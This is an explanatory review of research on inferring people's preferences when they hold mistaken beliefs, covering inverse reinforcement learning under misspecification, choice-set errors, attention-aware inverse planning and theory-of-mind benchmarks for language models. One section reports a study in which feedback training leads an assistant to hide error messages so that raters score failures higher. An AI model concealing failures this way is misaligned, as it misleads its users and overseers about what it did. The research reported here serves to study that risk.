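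Rane and colleagues call the bound tight and conclude that the risk grows rapidly with the mismatch. Mathematicians normally call an upper bound tight if some case reaches it or comes close. Viano and colleagues base their claim of tightness on an example with a starting point and two final places, one worth 1 per step and the other −1. In the expert's world, the action that should lead to the good place sometimes leads to the bad one, while in the learner's world it always works. The gap in this example is

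*γ* / (1 − *γ*) · *d*

With *γ* = 0.9 and *d* = 2, the gap is 18, a tenth of the bound. Both grow in proportion to *d*, but the gap in this example is always smaller than the bound by a factor of 1 / (1 − *γ*).

The example is even more worrying than the bound. When *d* is 2, the expert can't reach the good place and always ends up in the bad one. The learner could reach the good place, but it copies the expert and gets −9 instead of 9. This is the worst possible result in that example, and it closely resembles Alice's situation.

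Viano and colleagues study experts who act in a different world from the learner, such as someone who demonstrates driving in a car with different technical characteristics. Alice, by contrast, acts in the real town but plans with a simplified map. If she only overlooks openings and never goes through one by accident, she takes the same path in the town as on her map, so the result still applies. If she overlooks a wall, she will walk into it, and her real path will differ from the one she planned.

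Viano and colleagues also ran experiments in small grid worlds, where the standard method did worse as the mismatch grew. That mismatch was random noise in where each step led, so the mazes that Rane and colleagues simulated are more direct evidence about overlooked passages.

### Why a nearly correct map may not be enough

Skalse and Abate show that a slightly wrong map can make the inferred reward function much less accurate than a bound that shrinks with *d* suggests. They measure the function's error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the estimated and true rewards rank every possible way of acting in the same order. They prove that if the machine has even a slightly wrong *T*, nothing guarantees an error below 0.5, a level at which two reward functions are almost unrelated. The same is true if the machine is slightly wrong about *γ*, which determines how much the person cares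 about later rewards.

Even a tiny error in the machine's estimate of what a person believes can matter. Suppose Alice seems indifferent to trying a door, and the machine estimates that she gives it a 99% chance of opening. She may not care what happens at the door, or she may value its opening at 1 and its being stuck at −99, which also averages to 0. If she actually gives it a 98% chance, the second explanation is wrong, because trying the door would be worth −1 to her and she would avoid it. The machine can't rule this explanation out, and multiplying both values by a thousand makes the error a thousand times larger.

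The two results are compatible because they address different questions. Viano and colleagues give a limit on how badly the machine can do on one task in one environment. It can do well there with a wrong reward function, as long as it visits the right places. Skalse and Abate consider whether the reward function would also correctly rank other ways of acting, which matters when the machine uses it in a new situation.

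Some mistakes about the person are harmless. Skalse and Abate show that a machine can be wrong about *β* by any amount and still get the ranking right, provided that the rest of its model is correct and it knows exactly how the person behaves. It can therefore misjudge how often Alice slips, but it must be right about which doors she believes are open. In practice, the machine sees only a sample of her behaviour, and Skalse and Abate prove that small errors in observed behaviour can also lead to large errors in the reward function.

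How alarming this is depends partly on how one measures the error. In 2022, Hong and colleagues used the straight-line distance between two reward functions. Skalse and Abate object that multiplying every reward by a large number looks like a serious error on this measure, even though it changes no preference. They also object that two sets of tiny rewards can look almost identical even when they rank everything in opposite orders.

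These theorems are about guarantees, which a single strange reward function can break, but real preferences may be less strange. Skalse and Abate suggest that designers might avoid some of the problem by restricting which reward functions the machine considers, as long as the true one remains among them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* aims to show how closely a model must match the person for a machine to infer her rewards accurately.

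### Which wrong choice sets do harm?

An overlooked passage is a mistake in the map, but it also means the machine has the wrong choice set. Freedman and colleagues tested what happens when the machine's choice set differs from the options the person considered. They left out cases in which the person picks an option outside the machine's set, because the machine would then detect its mistake and could fall back on safe behaviour.

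The experiments used four grid worlds of 20 by 20 squares, with a goal in one corner and lava along the way. A simulated person picked the best route from her choice set, the routes she had in mind. The robot inferred her rewards from this route twice, once with the correct choice set and once with a wrong one, and planned its own route each time. The loss is how much worse the robot did, by her true rewards, when it used the wrong choice set. Reaching the goal was worth 2. Each class of error had 24 runs with randomly chosen sets.

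| Class | The robot's choice set | Had the person considered the best option? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out some options she considered | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds options she did not consider | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds options she did not consider | No | 0.23 |
| B3 | Does both | No | 2.06 |

On average, the wrong choice set did little harm when the person had considered the best option. If Alice prefers fast food, for example, the robot will still get her taste right when it wrongly assumes that she thought of the bakery. Swapping the robot's choice set with the person's turns A1 into A2, and vice versa. Freedman and colleagues prove that such errors cancel out on average if both directions are equally likely and the person would choose the same thing from either set. A machine with a complete map of the town only ever adds options,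 so the two directions are not equally likely.

The worst losses came from B3, the class in which every alternative in the robot's choice set can be better than what the person chose. When that happens, the robot concludes that she wanted the worst option available and learns the opposite of her real preferences. In one example, she took a long route through lava because the only other route she considered was slightly worse. The only alternatives the robot knew of were shorter routes with less lava, so it inferred that she liked both lava and long routes.

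Alice belongs in B2, because the machine's choice set adds a bakery that she would have preferred. This class is usually milder, since the machine's choice set includes everything the person considered. If she considered at least two options, she preferred her choice to another option in the set, so it can't look like the worst. But Alice considered only the fast-food place. The machine gets her preference backwards because she goes to the worse of the two places in its choice set.

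The averages are uncertain. Neither B average reaches two standard errors above zero. The median loss was zero in every class, and most of B3's average came from a few very bad runs, the worst with a loss of 24.7. Random sets also differ from real oversights. In another experiment, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as someone might if they took "goal" to mean the end of the task, so she missed a route that avoided the lava altogether. The loss was 0.67.

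Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards a large choice set, because this makes the reversal in B3 less likely. This is poor advice in Alice's case, because the machine's choice set is already larger than hers, and adding more places she has never thought of would give the machine more false evidence about her taste.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Developers also infer preferences from choices when they train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a rater picks the better of two outputs. A program fits a reward function to many such choices, usually with the soft choice rule, and the developers train the chatbot to produce outputs with high rewards.

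A comparison is easier to interpret than a walk, because the program has a record of the two outputs the rater saw. Suppose she picks the better of two poor answers without knowing that a good one was possible. The program correctly infers that she prefers the answer she picked to the other one, and it infers nothing false about the good one. A thumbs-up for a single answer is more ambiguous, because she may give it to a mediocre answer if she thinks nobody could do better.

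Ignorance can also affect how a person compares options she is shown. Suppose an assistant shows Alice two suggestions for coffee, a fast-food restaurant and a bakery reached through the unlocked building. She doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she thinks the bakery route is a mistake and picks the other suggestion. The assistant then wrongly infers that she prefers fast food. This example goes beyond the evidence on choice sets, because Freedman and colleagues tested only demonstrations.

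Raters may also not know what the system did to produce an output. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a rater who sees only part of the system's work and fills in the rest with her own beliefs. If the program assumes that she saw everything, it learns to reward what looks good to her, even when it does not benefit her.

In one example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant installs software and can add a command that hides error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 to the user if she sees the error and −6 if she doesn't, because a hidden failure is harder to fix, and no attempt is worth 0. The user rates the assistant from its log. When the log shows neither success nor failure, she thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried, so she gives it −0.6. Hiding the error raises the score from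 −5 to −0.6 but lowers the actual value from −5 to −6, so training will favour hiding errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation.

An overly suspicious rater causes a different problem. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and the rater suspects that the assistant skipped it. Training then favours long logs that prove the work was done, although she would rather not read them. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work instead of discussing what to do next. They prove that if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, then behaviour that looks best to her but is not best must involve one of these two problems.

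Raters may learn to suspect hidden errors. In the first example, hiding errors stops helping the system once the rater thinks an unexplained silence means a hidden failure more than 83% of the time. Lang and colleagues accept that a perfect reasoner who knew exactly how the system behaves would give correct feedback on average, but they consider such a rater unrealistic. Their examples are deliberately simple and use simulated raters. For evidence from language models, they cite 2024 studies by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, in which deceptive behaviour emerged when evaluators had limited information or time.

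Knowing exactly what the rater believes does not always solve the problem. A successful installation looks the same to her whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, so her ratings can't show whether she would mind. However many ratings she gives, a reward function that strongly favours switching them off fits as well as one that doesn't. In the example with long logs, though, her ratings are enough to work out what she wants. Lang and colleagues prove that in such cases, small errors about her beliefs lead to only small errors about her preferences.

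## How can machines infer what a person noticed as well as what the person wants?

A machine can't infer both Alice's taste and her beliefs from her behaviour alone, but a person's goal is often clear in advance. Someone playing a landing game wants to land, and a driver wants to arrive without crashing. When such a person does something odd, the likely reason is something she believes or has overlooked, not an unusual taste. A machine can learn about her beliefs from these cases, then use what it has learned to infer what she wants when her goal is unclear.

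### Beliefs first, wants later

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, proposed an early method of this kind. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the machine knows how the world works and searches for the person's rewards. Reddy and colleagues reversed this for a set of training tasks. For each task *i*, the machine knows the rewards *R*ᵢ and searches for the transition function *T̃* that the person seems to be planning with:

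*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) = Σ *T̃*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · [*R*ᵢ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *γ* · *V*ᵢ(*s*′)]

The best *T̃* makes the person's recorded actions most probable under the soft choice rule. *T̃* describes what she expected to happen after each action, so the machine can't simply learn it from what did happen.

Solving this equation for every candidate *T̃* takes too long except in small worlds. The machine therefore adjusts *Q* and *T̃* together and pays a penalty whenever the two sides of the equation disagree. It minimises

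−Σ log *π*(*a* | *s*) + (*ρ*/2) · Σ *δ*²

The first sum runs over the recorded actions, *δ* is the difference between the two sides of the equation, and *ρ* sets the size of the penalty.

One training task is not enough, because a machine that has seen only one can explain any action by supposing that the person expected the action to take her straight to her target. With several targets this explanation fails, because the same button press can't lead to all of them.

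Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people in a 7-by-7 grid who were confused about their buttons, so that pressing "left" might move them down. The estimates of *T̃* became more accurate as the number of targets grew. Once the method had learned this confusion, a standard program could work out what a simulated person wanted on a new task, but the program failed when it assumed that she knew her buttons. Reddy and colleagues also tried a variant of an older algorithm that estimates rewards and beliefs at the same time, which did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

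Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The nine landing sites served as the training tasks. Each person played 45 rounds without help and 45 with help. The players crashed often, and according to the method, their actions would have made more sense if the game had run more slowly. To help them, a program worked out where the player expected the craft to go after each press and fired the thrusters that would actually take it there.

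With help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (*p* < 0.0001 for both). They also agreed more strongly that the game carried out their intended actions (5.25 out of 7, compared with 2.75 without help).

The study does not show why the help worked. The help slowed the craft by 30% on average, and a slow craft may be easier to land whatever the player believes. The players' behaviour also does not show whether they misjudged the game's speed or judged it correctly and couldn't react in time. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they had no way to check the estimated beliefs against what the players really believed.

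This kind of help would not benefit Alice, because every step she takes already leads where she expects. She needs a machine that uses its estimate of her beliefs to reinterpret her choices. If the machine has seen her walk round buildings with open passages on errands whose destination it knew, such as the trip to the tram stop, it can plan with her map to explain where she buys coffee. This requires assuming that she uses the same map for both kinds of trip.

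### Estimating what a driver ignores

The Lunar Lander players seemed to be wrong about how the game worked. A person can also know how something works but leave it out of her plan. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) try to infer such omissions from how someone drives.

They start from value-guided construal, in which a person keeps a detail in mind if it improves her plan by more than the effort it takes. They add a bias for each kind of object, so that someone from snowy North Dakota may have a habit of looking out for ice while someone from southern California may not. The probability that a driver in situation *s* adopts the construal *C* is

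*π*(*C* | *s*) ∝ exp(VOR(*s*, *C*) + Σ *λ*ᵢ · *n*ᵢ(*C*))

VOR is the value of representation from the original theory, *n*ᵢ is the number of objects of kind *i* that the construal includes, and *λ*ᵢ is the driver's bias towards that kind. A driver with a negative *λ*ᵢ tends to ignore objects of that kind.

In their grid world, a driver earns 100 points for reaching the goal. She loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the trip. On ice, the car slips sideways 40% of the time. If a patch of ice has cones on both sides, she loses an average of 4 points by driving over it (40% of 10). If it has parked cars on both sides, she loses an average of 80, because a slip means losing 100 for the crash and missing the 100 for reaching the goal. If we ignore the small loss from steering round the ice and assume that she has the cones and cars in mind, she will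 usually behave as follows.

| Bias about ice | Gain needed to keep a patch in mind | Ice between cones | Ice between parked cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| *λ* = 0 | More than 1 | Notices | Notices |
| *λ* = −10 | More than 11 | Ignores | Notices |
| *λ* = −100 | More than 101 | Ignores | Ignores |

To estimate the biases, the machine works backwards from the path:

*P*(path | *λ*) = Σ *P*(path | *C*) · *π*(*C* | *s*₁)

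The sum covers every construal the driver might have adopted in her starting position, *s*₁. For each one, the machine calculates the probability that she would take this path if she had only those objects in mind, and multiplies it by the probability that someone with these biases would adopt that construal. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the set of *λ*s that makes all her recorded paths most probable. Unlike the observers in earlier examples, the machine uses no prior.

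Suppose drivers cross the ice 5% of the time when they have it in mind and 80% of the time when they don't. A driver with no bias has ice between cones in mind about 95% of the time, so she crosses it about 9% of the time. A driver with a bias of −10 almost never has it in mind, so she crosses it about 80% of the time. Seeing a driver cross the ice once therefore favours a bias of −10 over no bias by about 9 to 1.

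### The blind spots that are hardest to find

Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers, each with biases between −50 and 50 for ice, cones and parked cars. Every driver made five trips through each of 25 layouts. From each driver's 125 trips, the method recovered the biases for ice and cones well but had trouble with the bias for parked cars.

This is because a bias can be inferred only if it changes how someone drives. Overlooking a parked car directly ahead carries a penalty of about 200. Even for a driver with a bias of −50, only 51 units count against keeping the car in mind, so she notices it, as does a driver with a bias of 50. If the car is well away from her route, she drives the same way whether or not she notices it. The bias that could do the most damage is therefore the hardest to infer, because the stakes usually outweigh it. The penalty for ignoring a cone is small, so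 drivers who tend to ignore cones reveal that bias in how they drive.

By the same reasoning, Alice's oversight should be easy to detect, since she only misses out on a better coffee. But the machine would have to know that she wants the better coffee, just as it knew exactly what the drivers wanted in these simulations.

### Could a taste for ice explain the driving?

Banerjee and colleagues tested whether a machine could reproduce a driver's behaviour using rewards alone, without estimating her attention. It might, for example, treat a driver who ignores ice as one who likes it. The test used one layout and 100 trips by a simulated driver who tended to ignore ice. They gave an inverse reinforcement learning program the true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice, with an optional extra bonus for ice between cones. The program could also adjust how randomly it assumed the driver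 acted and how much it assumed she cared about later rewards.

Even the best fit did not reproduce her behaviour. The original driver crossed two patches of ice between cones about equally often, while the fitted one crossed the first and largely avoided the second. The fitted driver was also more erratic and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

A likely reason is that ignoring ice and liking it lead to different plans. Someone who ignores ice treats it as ordinary road and has no reason to seek it out or prepare for a slip, whereas someone who likes it goes out of her way to reach it and still prepares for a slip.

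This is a single example, and the researchers chose the layout to show that such a failure can happen. They also allowed only a small set of rewards. A program that could give every square its own bonus might have copied the driver more closely. But a bonus on one square would not help predict what she does on another road, where a tendency to ignore ice would still affect her choices.

### Twelve minutes of driving

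The other test used ten scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. Banerjee and colleagues picked scenes in which drivers had to merge, change lanes or give way. They simulated 215 drivers with different biases. Each driver made eight nine-second trips through every scene, for a total of 12 minutes of driving per driver.

To save time, they took a neural network that had already learned to drive and hid some of the vehicles from it, rather than working out a new plan for every construal. In one motorway scene, the network drove almost as well when it saw only the vehicle it had to pass as when it saw them all. It headed straight for its goal and crashed when it saw only a vehicle behind it.

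The three biases in this test concerned where another vehicle was, which way it was heading and whether it was coming closer. The method recovered all three reliably. The estimates were worse with less than about 12 minutes of driving and hardly improved with more.

The test used real road layouts and real movements of other vehicles, but the drivers under study were simulated. The same model produced their behaviour and then inferred their biases from it, so the test shows that the calculation works if people attend to things as the model assumes, but not that they do. The model also fixes a driver's construal at the start of each trip, whereas a real driver who has overlooked a cyclist may notice him a second later, just as Alice may see a customer come out of the building with a croissant.

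### Too many things to overlook

In the traffic scenes, every construal contained exactly one other vehicle, so a scene with 15 vehicles had 15 construals. If a driver could have any combination of those vehicles in mind, there would be 32,768. Banerjee and colleagues needed an hour to evaluate 166 construals on one graphics processor, so evaluating all 32,768 would take more than eight days. They point out that better use of the hardware would make this much faster, but each additional vehicle would double the number of construals.

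Inferring what someone wants at the same time makes the list even longer. The observer model in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) lists every combination of a goal and a starting state of the world. Four goals and ten doors, each open or locked, give 4,096 combinations. The model limits the number by assuming that the actor knows the true state. If the actor could also be wrong about each door, there would be more than four million.

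Faster computers would help with long lists of possible explanations, but the lists must also include the right ones. Banerjee and colleagues chose the kinds of bias beforehand, as the researchers in the maze study had done with notches, and they suggest that future programs could learn them from large amounts of data. If the true explanation is missing, the calculation divides the probability among the wrong ones. If Alice has seen the open door but thinks the building is private, a machine that considers only whether she noticed the door and which coffee she likes will be wrong about one or the other.

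### Sharing people's concepts

A machine might come up with better candidates if it used the same concepts as people. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues argue in *Concept Alignment* (2024) that AI systems need to share our concepts before we can hope to align them with our values. They give the example of a young child who thinks that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. An adult and this child will find it hard to agree on how to share the juice fairly, even if both want to be fair.

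Two speakers can use the same word for different concepts. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word might mean the rabbit, a part of it or a stage in its life, and the pointing fits all three. Rane and colleagues therefore want AI systems to connect words with images, sounds and touch, and to correct misunderstandings through conversation, so that people can talk with these systems as effectively as with one another.

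To measure progress, they suggest comparing a neural network's representations with people's, and borrowing measures from research on conversation. One of these, complexity matching, measures how much information two people exchange through the patterns in their behaviour over time. In earlier research it rose during friendly conversations and fell during arguments. Studies of children could also provide a standard for machines by showing what people normally know about an apple at each age.

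This is a research programme, with no algorithm or experiment. It does not specify how similar two concepts must be, beyond what one could expect of a reasonable person, or whose concept should count when reasonable people differ.

It also leaves Alice's problem largely unsolved. She and the machine may have the same concepts of doors, buildings and bakeries, and differ only in whether they consider this door. If the machine represented the town exactly as she does, it would miss the door too. To help her, it needs an accurate map of its own and a separate estimate of hers.

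### Asking her, or telling her about the door

A machine that can talk to Alice can ask what she knew instead of inferring everything from her walks. Asking what she prefers is less reliable. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), for example, participants ranked urgency as the most important reason for wanting an AI system to draft something for them, but their choices in made-up situations depended on how much effort the writing would take and hardly at all on urgency. Systems built on what people said they wanted did worse than simple ones that ignored it.

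The machine can also tell Alice about the door and see what she does next, even if it isn't sure that she has overlooked it. In the maze example, suppose it has seen only her two walks to yellow. Joint inference then gives a probability of 64% that she prefers yellow, and 35% that she prefers pink and hasn't noticed the notches. Suppose also that, if she prefers pink, reaching it is worth 2 units more to her than reaching yellow, and that the annoyance of a hint takes away 0.2 units. A hint is then worthwhile whenever the second probability is above 10%, so the machine should give one even though it thinks she probably prefers yellow.

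Reddy and colleagues describe similar earlier work by Rafferty and others, in which a program infers a student's mistaken beliefs from her moves in an educational game and uses them to give her personalized hints. The program can only identify mistaken beliefs that the researchers listed in advance.

Assistants based on language models can draw on much broader knowledge. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) separates what a user states from what she leaves unsaid, such as her assumptions and detailed requirements. A good answer depends on both, so the assistant must infer or ask about what is unstated. In *PROPER Agents* (2026), an assistant that looks for relevant things a user has not asked about gave more useful help than strong alternatives in three domains. The gains were largest where users had not mentioned important risks, constraints or trade-offs.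 Identifying what was missing mattered more than the ability to write a good response.

The difficulty is knowing when to speak. *PASK* (2026) tested whether models could use a user's profile and a fragment of her activity to tell whether she needed help. When she did, Claude-Haiku-4.5 scored 38.9, GPT-5-Mini 66.5 and Gemini-3-Flash 83.3. Many models were good at either helping or staying silent, but not both. These were mostly small, fast models, so the scores are weak evidence about the strongest ones.

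People also have views about which interruptions are useful. *ProAgent* (2025) reports a study in which 20 participants tried several assistants in daily life. They wanted information they could act on, and disliked being asked whether they needed help. Some assistants offered help with advertisements on the underground while participants were looking at their phones. An assistant that mentioned every unlocked building to Alice would be just as tiresome. The calculation above justifies a hint about the bakery only because she may well want to go there.

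### Do language models realise that someone doesn't know?

An assistant can warn someone about an overlooked fact only if it realises that the person has overlooked it. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) describes an athlete, Matt, who often eats at a burger restaurant. His assistant has read that the burgers contain a banned growth hormone. If it assumes Matt has read this too, it will expect him to refuse the burger and won't warn him.

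Gu and colleagues wrote a test of this with the help of language models. They kept only stories that all three human judges approved, which left 1,147 stories of two sentences each. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model being tested answers three questions: whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

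| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

The models nearly always answered correctly that the person didn't know. They were much worse at predicting what she would do, and several did far worse than chance at judging whether her action was reasonable. GPT-4o scored 15% on that judgment, which means it usually judged Mary unreasonable for buying mouldy chips, as if she had known about the mould. Reward-only inference makes the same mistake about Alice. If a language model treats her as GPT-4o treated Mary, it could answer correctly that she doesn't know about the door and still conclude that she prefers fast food.

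Gu and colleagues found that models predicted what a person would do more accurately when first reminded of their own answer about the person's awareness. GPT-4o's score rose from 49.5% to 82.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 67.0% to 96.9%. On the question of reasonableness, Claude's score rose from 24.9% to 84.1%, but GPT-4o's reached only 42.2%. Asking the models to think step by step helped less. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned at length about the danger of the snake and concluded that the neighbour would call animal control, without considering that he couldn't see the snake.

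Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (October 2026) reported in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* how much of this gap they could close in three smaller models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, recognised that a character was unaware of something in 99.4% of the SimpleToM stories but predicted the character's behaviour correctly in only 28.9%. A reminder raised this to 63.2%. Adding brief training on an answered question from a related story raised it to 69.7%.

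A reminder is not always enough. On another test, which follows people's changing mental states over several scenes, Saxena and colleagues gave three models tables of what each character believed and felt. The models still answered only 42.2%, 22.0% and 14.5% of the questions correctly. These models had 7 to 20 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether the largest models have the same difficulty.

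*BASIS* (2026) sets a task that is closer to what an assistant does. A user asks for help with a missing software module, but her request is based on a mistaken belief about the cause. Doing what she asks would not fix the error, because she needs to switch to a different software environment. The model has to identify the user's belief and propose a solution, first separately and then with an instruction to base the solution on the belief. This can show whether a model that recognises a mistake also uses that knowledge to help.

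### Do these tests reward surface patterns?

A model may answer such questions correctly because they resemble text it has seen, without working out what anyone knows. Saxena and colleagues cite a study by Ullman in which small changes to familiar stories about false beliefs made language models fail. They also cite Quesque and Rossetti, who proposed that a genuine test of theory of mind must require people to distinguish another person's mental state from what they themselves know, and must rule out simpler explanations, such as matching keywords.

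Gu and colleagues designed SimpleToM with this objection in mind. Many older tests use sentences such as "Mei does not notice", so a model can find the answer by looking for the word "notice". The SimpleToM stories leave such words out, so the model has to infer that nobody can see into a can of Pringles. They also cover ten kinds of situation, from second-hand sales to locked phones, instead of repeating the classic story in which someone moves an object while its owner is away.

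However, the person in every SimpleToM story is unaware of the important fact, so a model could get a perfect score on the awareness question by always answering "no". Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smallest models in the study, scored 91.8% on awareness but only 22.1% on behaviour. High awareness scores are therefore weak evidence that a model can distinguish people who know the fact from people who don't. A fairer test would also include shoppers who had seen the mould.

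The low scores are harder to dismiss, because a habit of answering "no" can't explain all of them. It might explain some of the harsh judgments, since the right answer there is always that the action was reasonable, but models also make errors on the questions about behaviour, where they choose between two actions. Gu and colleagues also reworded the question about reasonableness in several ways, and three leading models still scored below chance.

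Improvements need the same scrutiny. Saxena and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B an answered question from a related story, without training the model. Its score on behaviour rose from 28.9% to 66.0%, but its score on reasonableness fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. If the example had taught the model to take Mary's ignorance into account, both scores should have risen. The model may instead have learned which kind of answer to give.

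Scores also depend on how researchers collect the answers. Gu and colleagues had tested the same model on the same stories and found 88.1% for awareness, 38.5% for behaviour and 54.6% for reasonableness. Saxena and colleagues calculated which of the listed answers had the highest probability under the model, and found 99.4%, 28.9% and 26.2%. In both studies, the model was much better at recognising that someone doesn't know something than at predicting what she will do, but its scores for judging whether her behaviour is reasonable differed by 28 percentage points.
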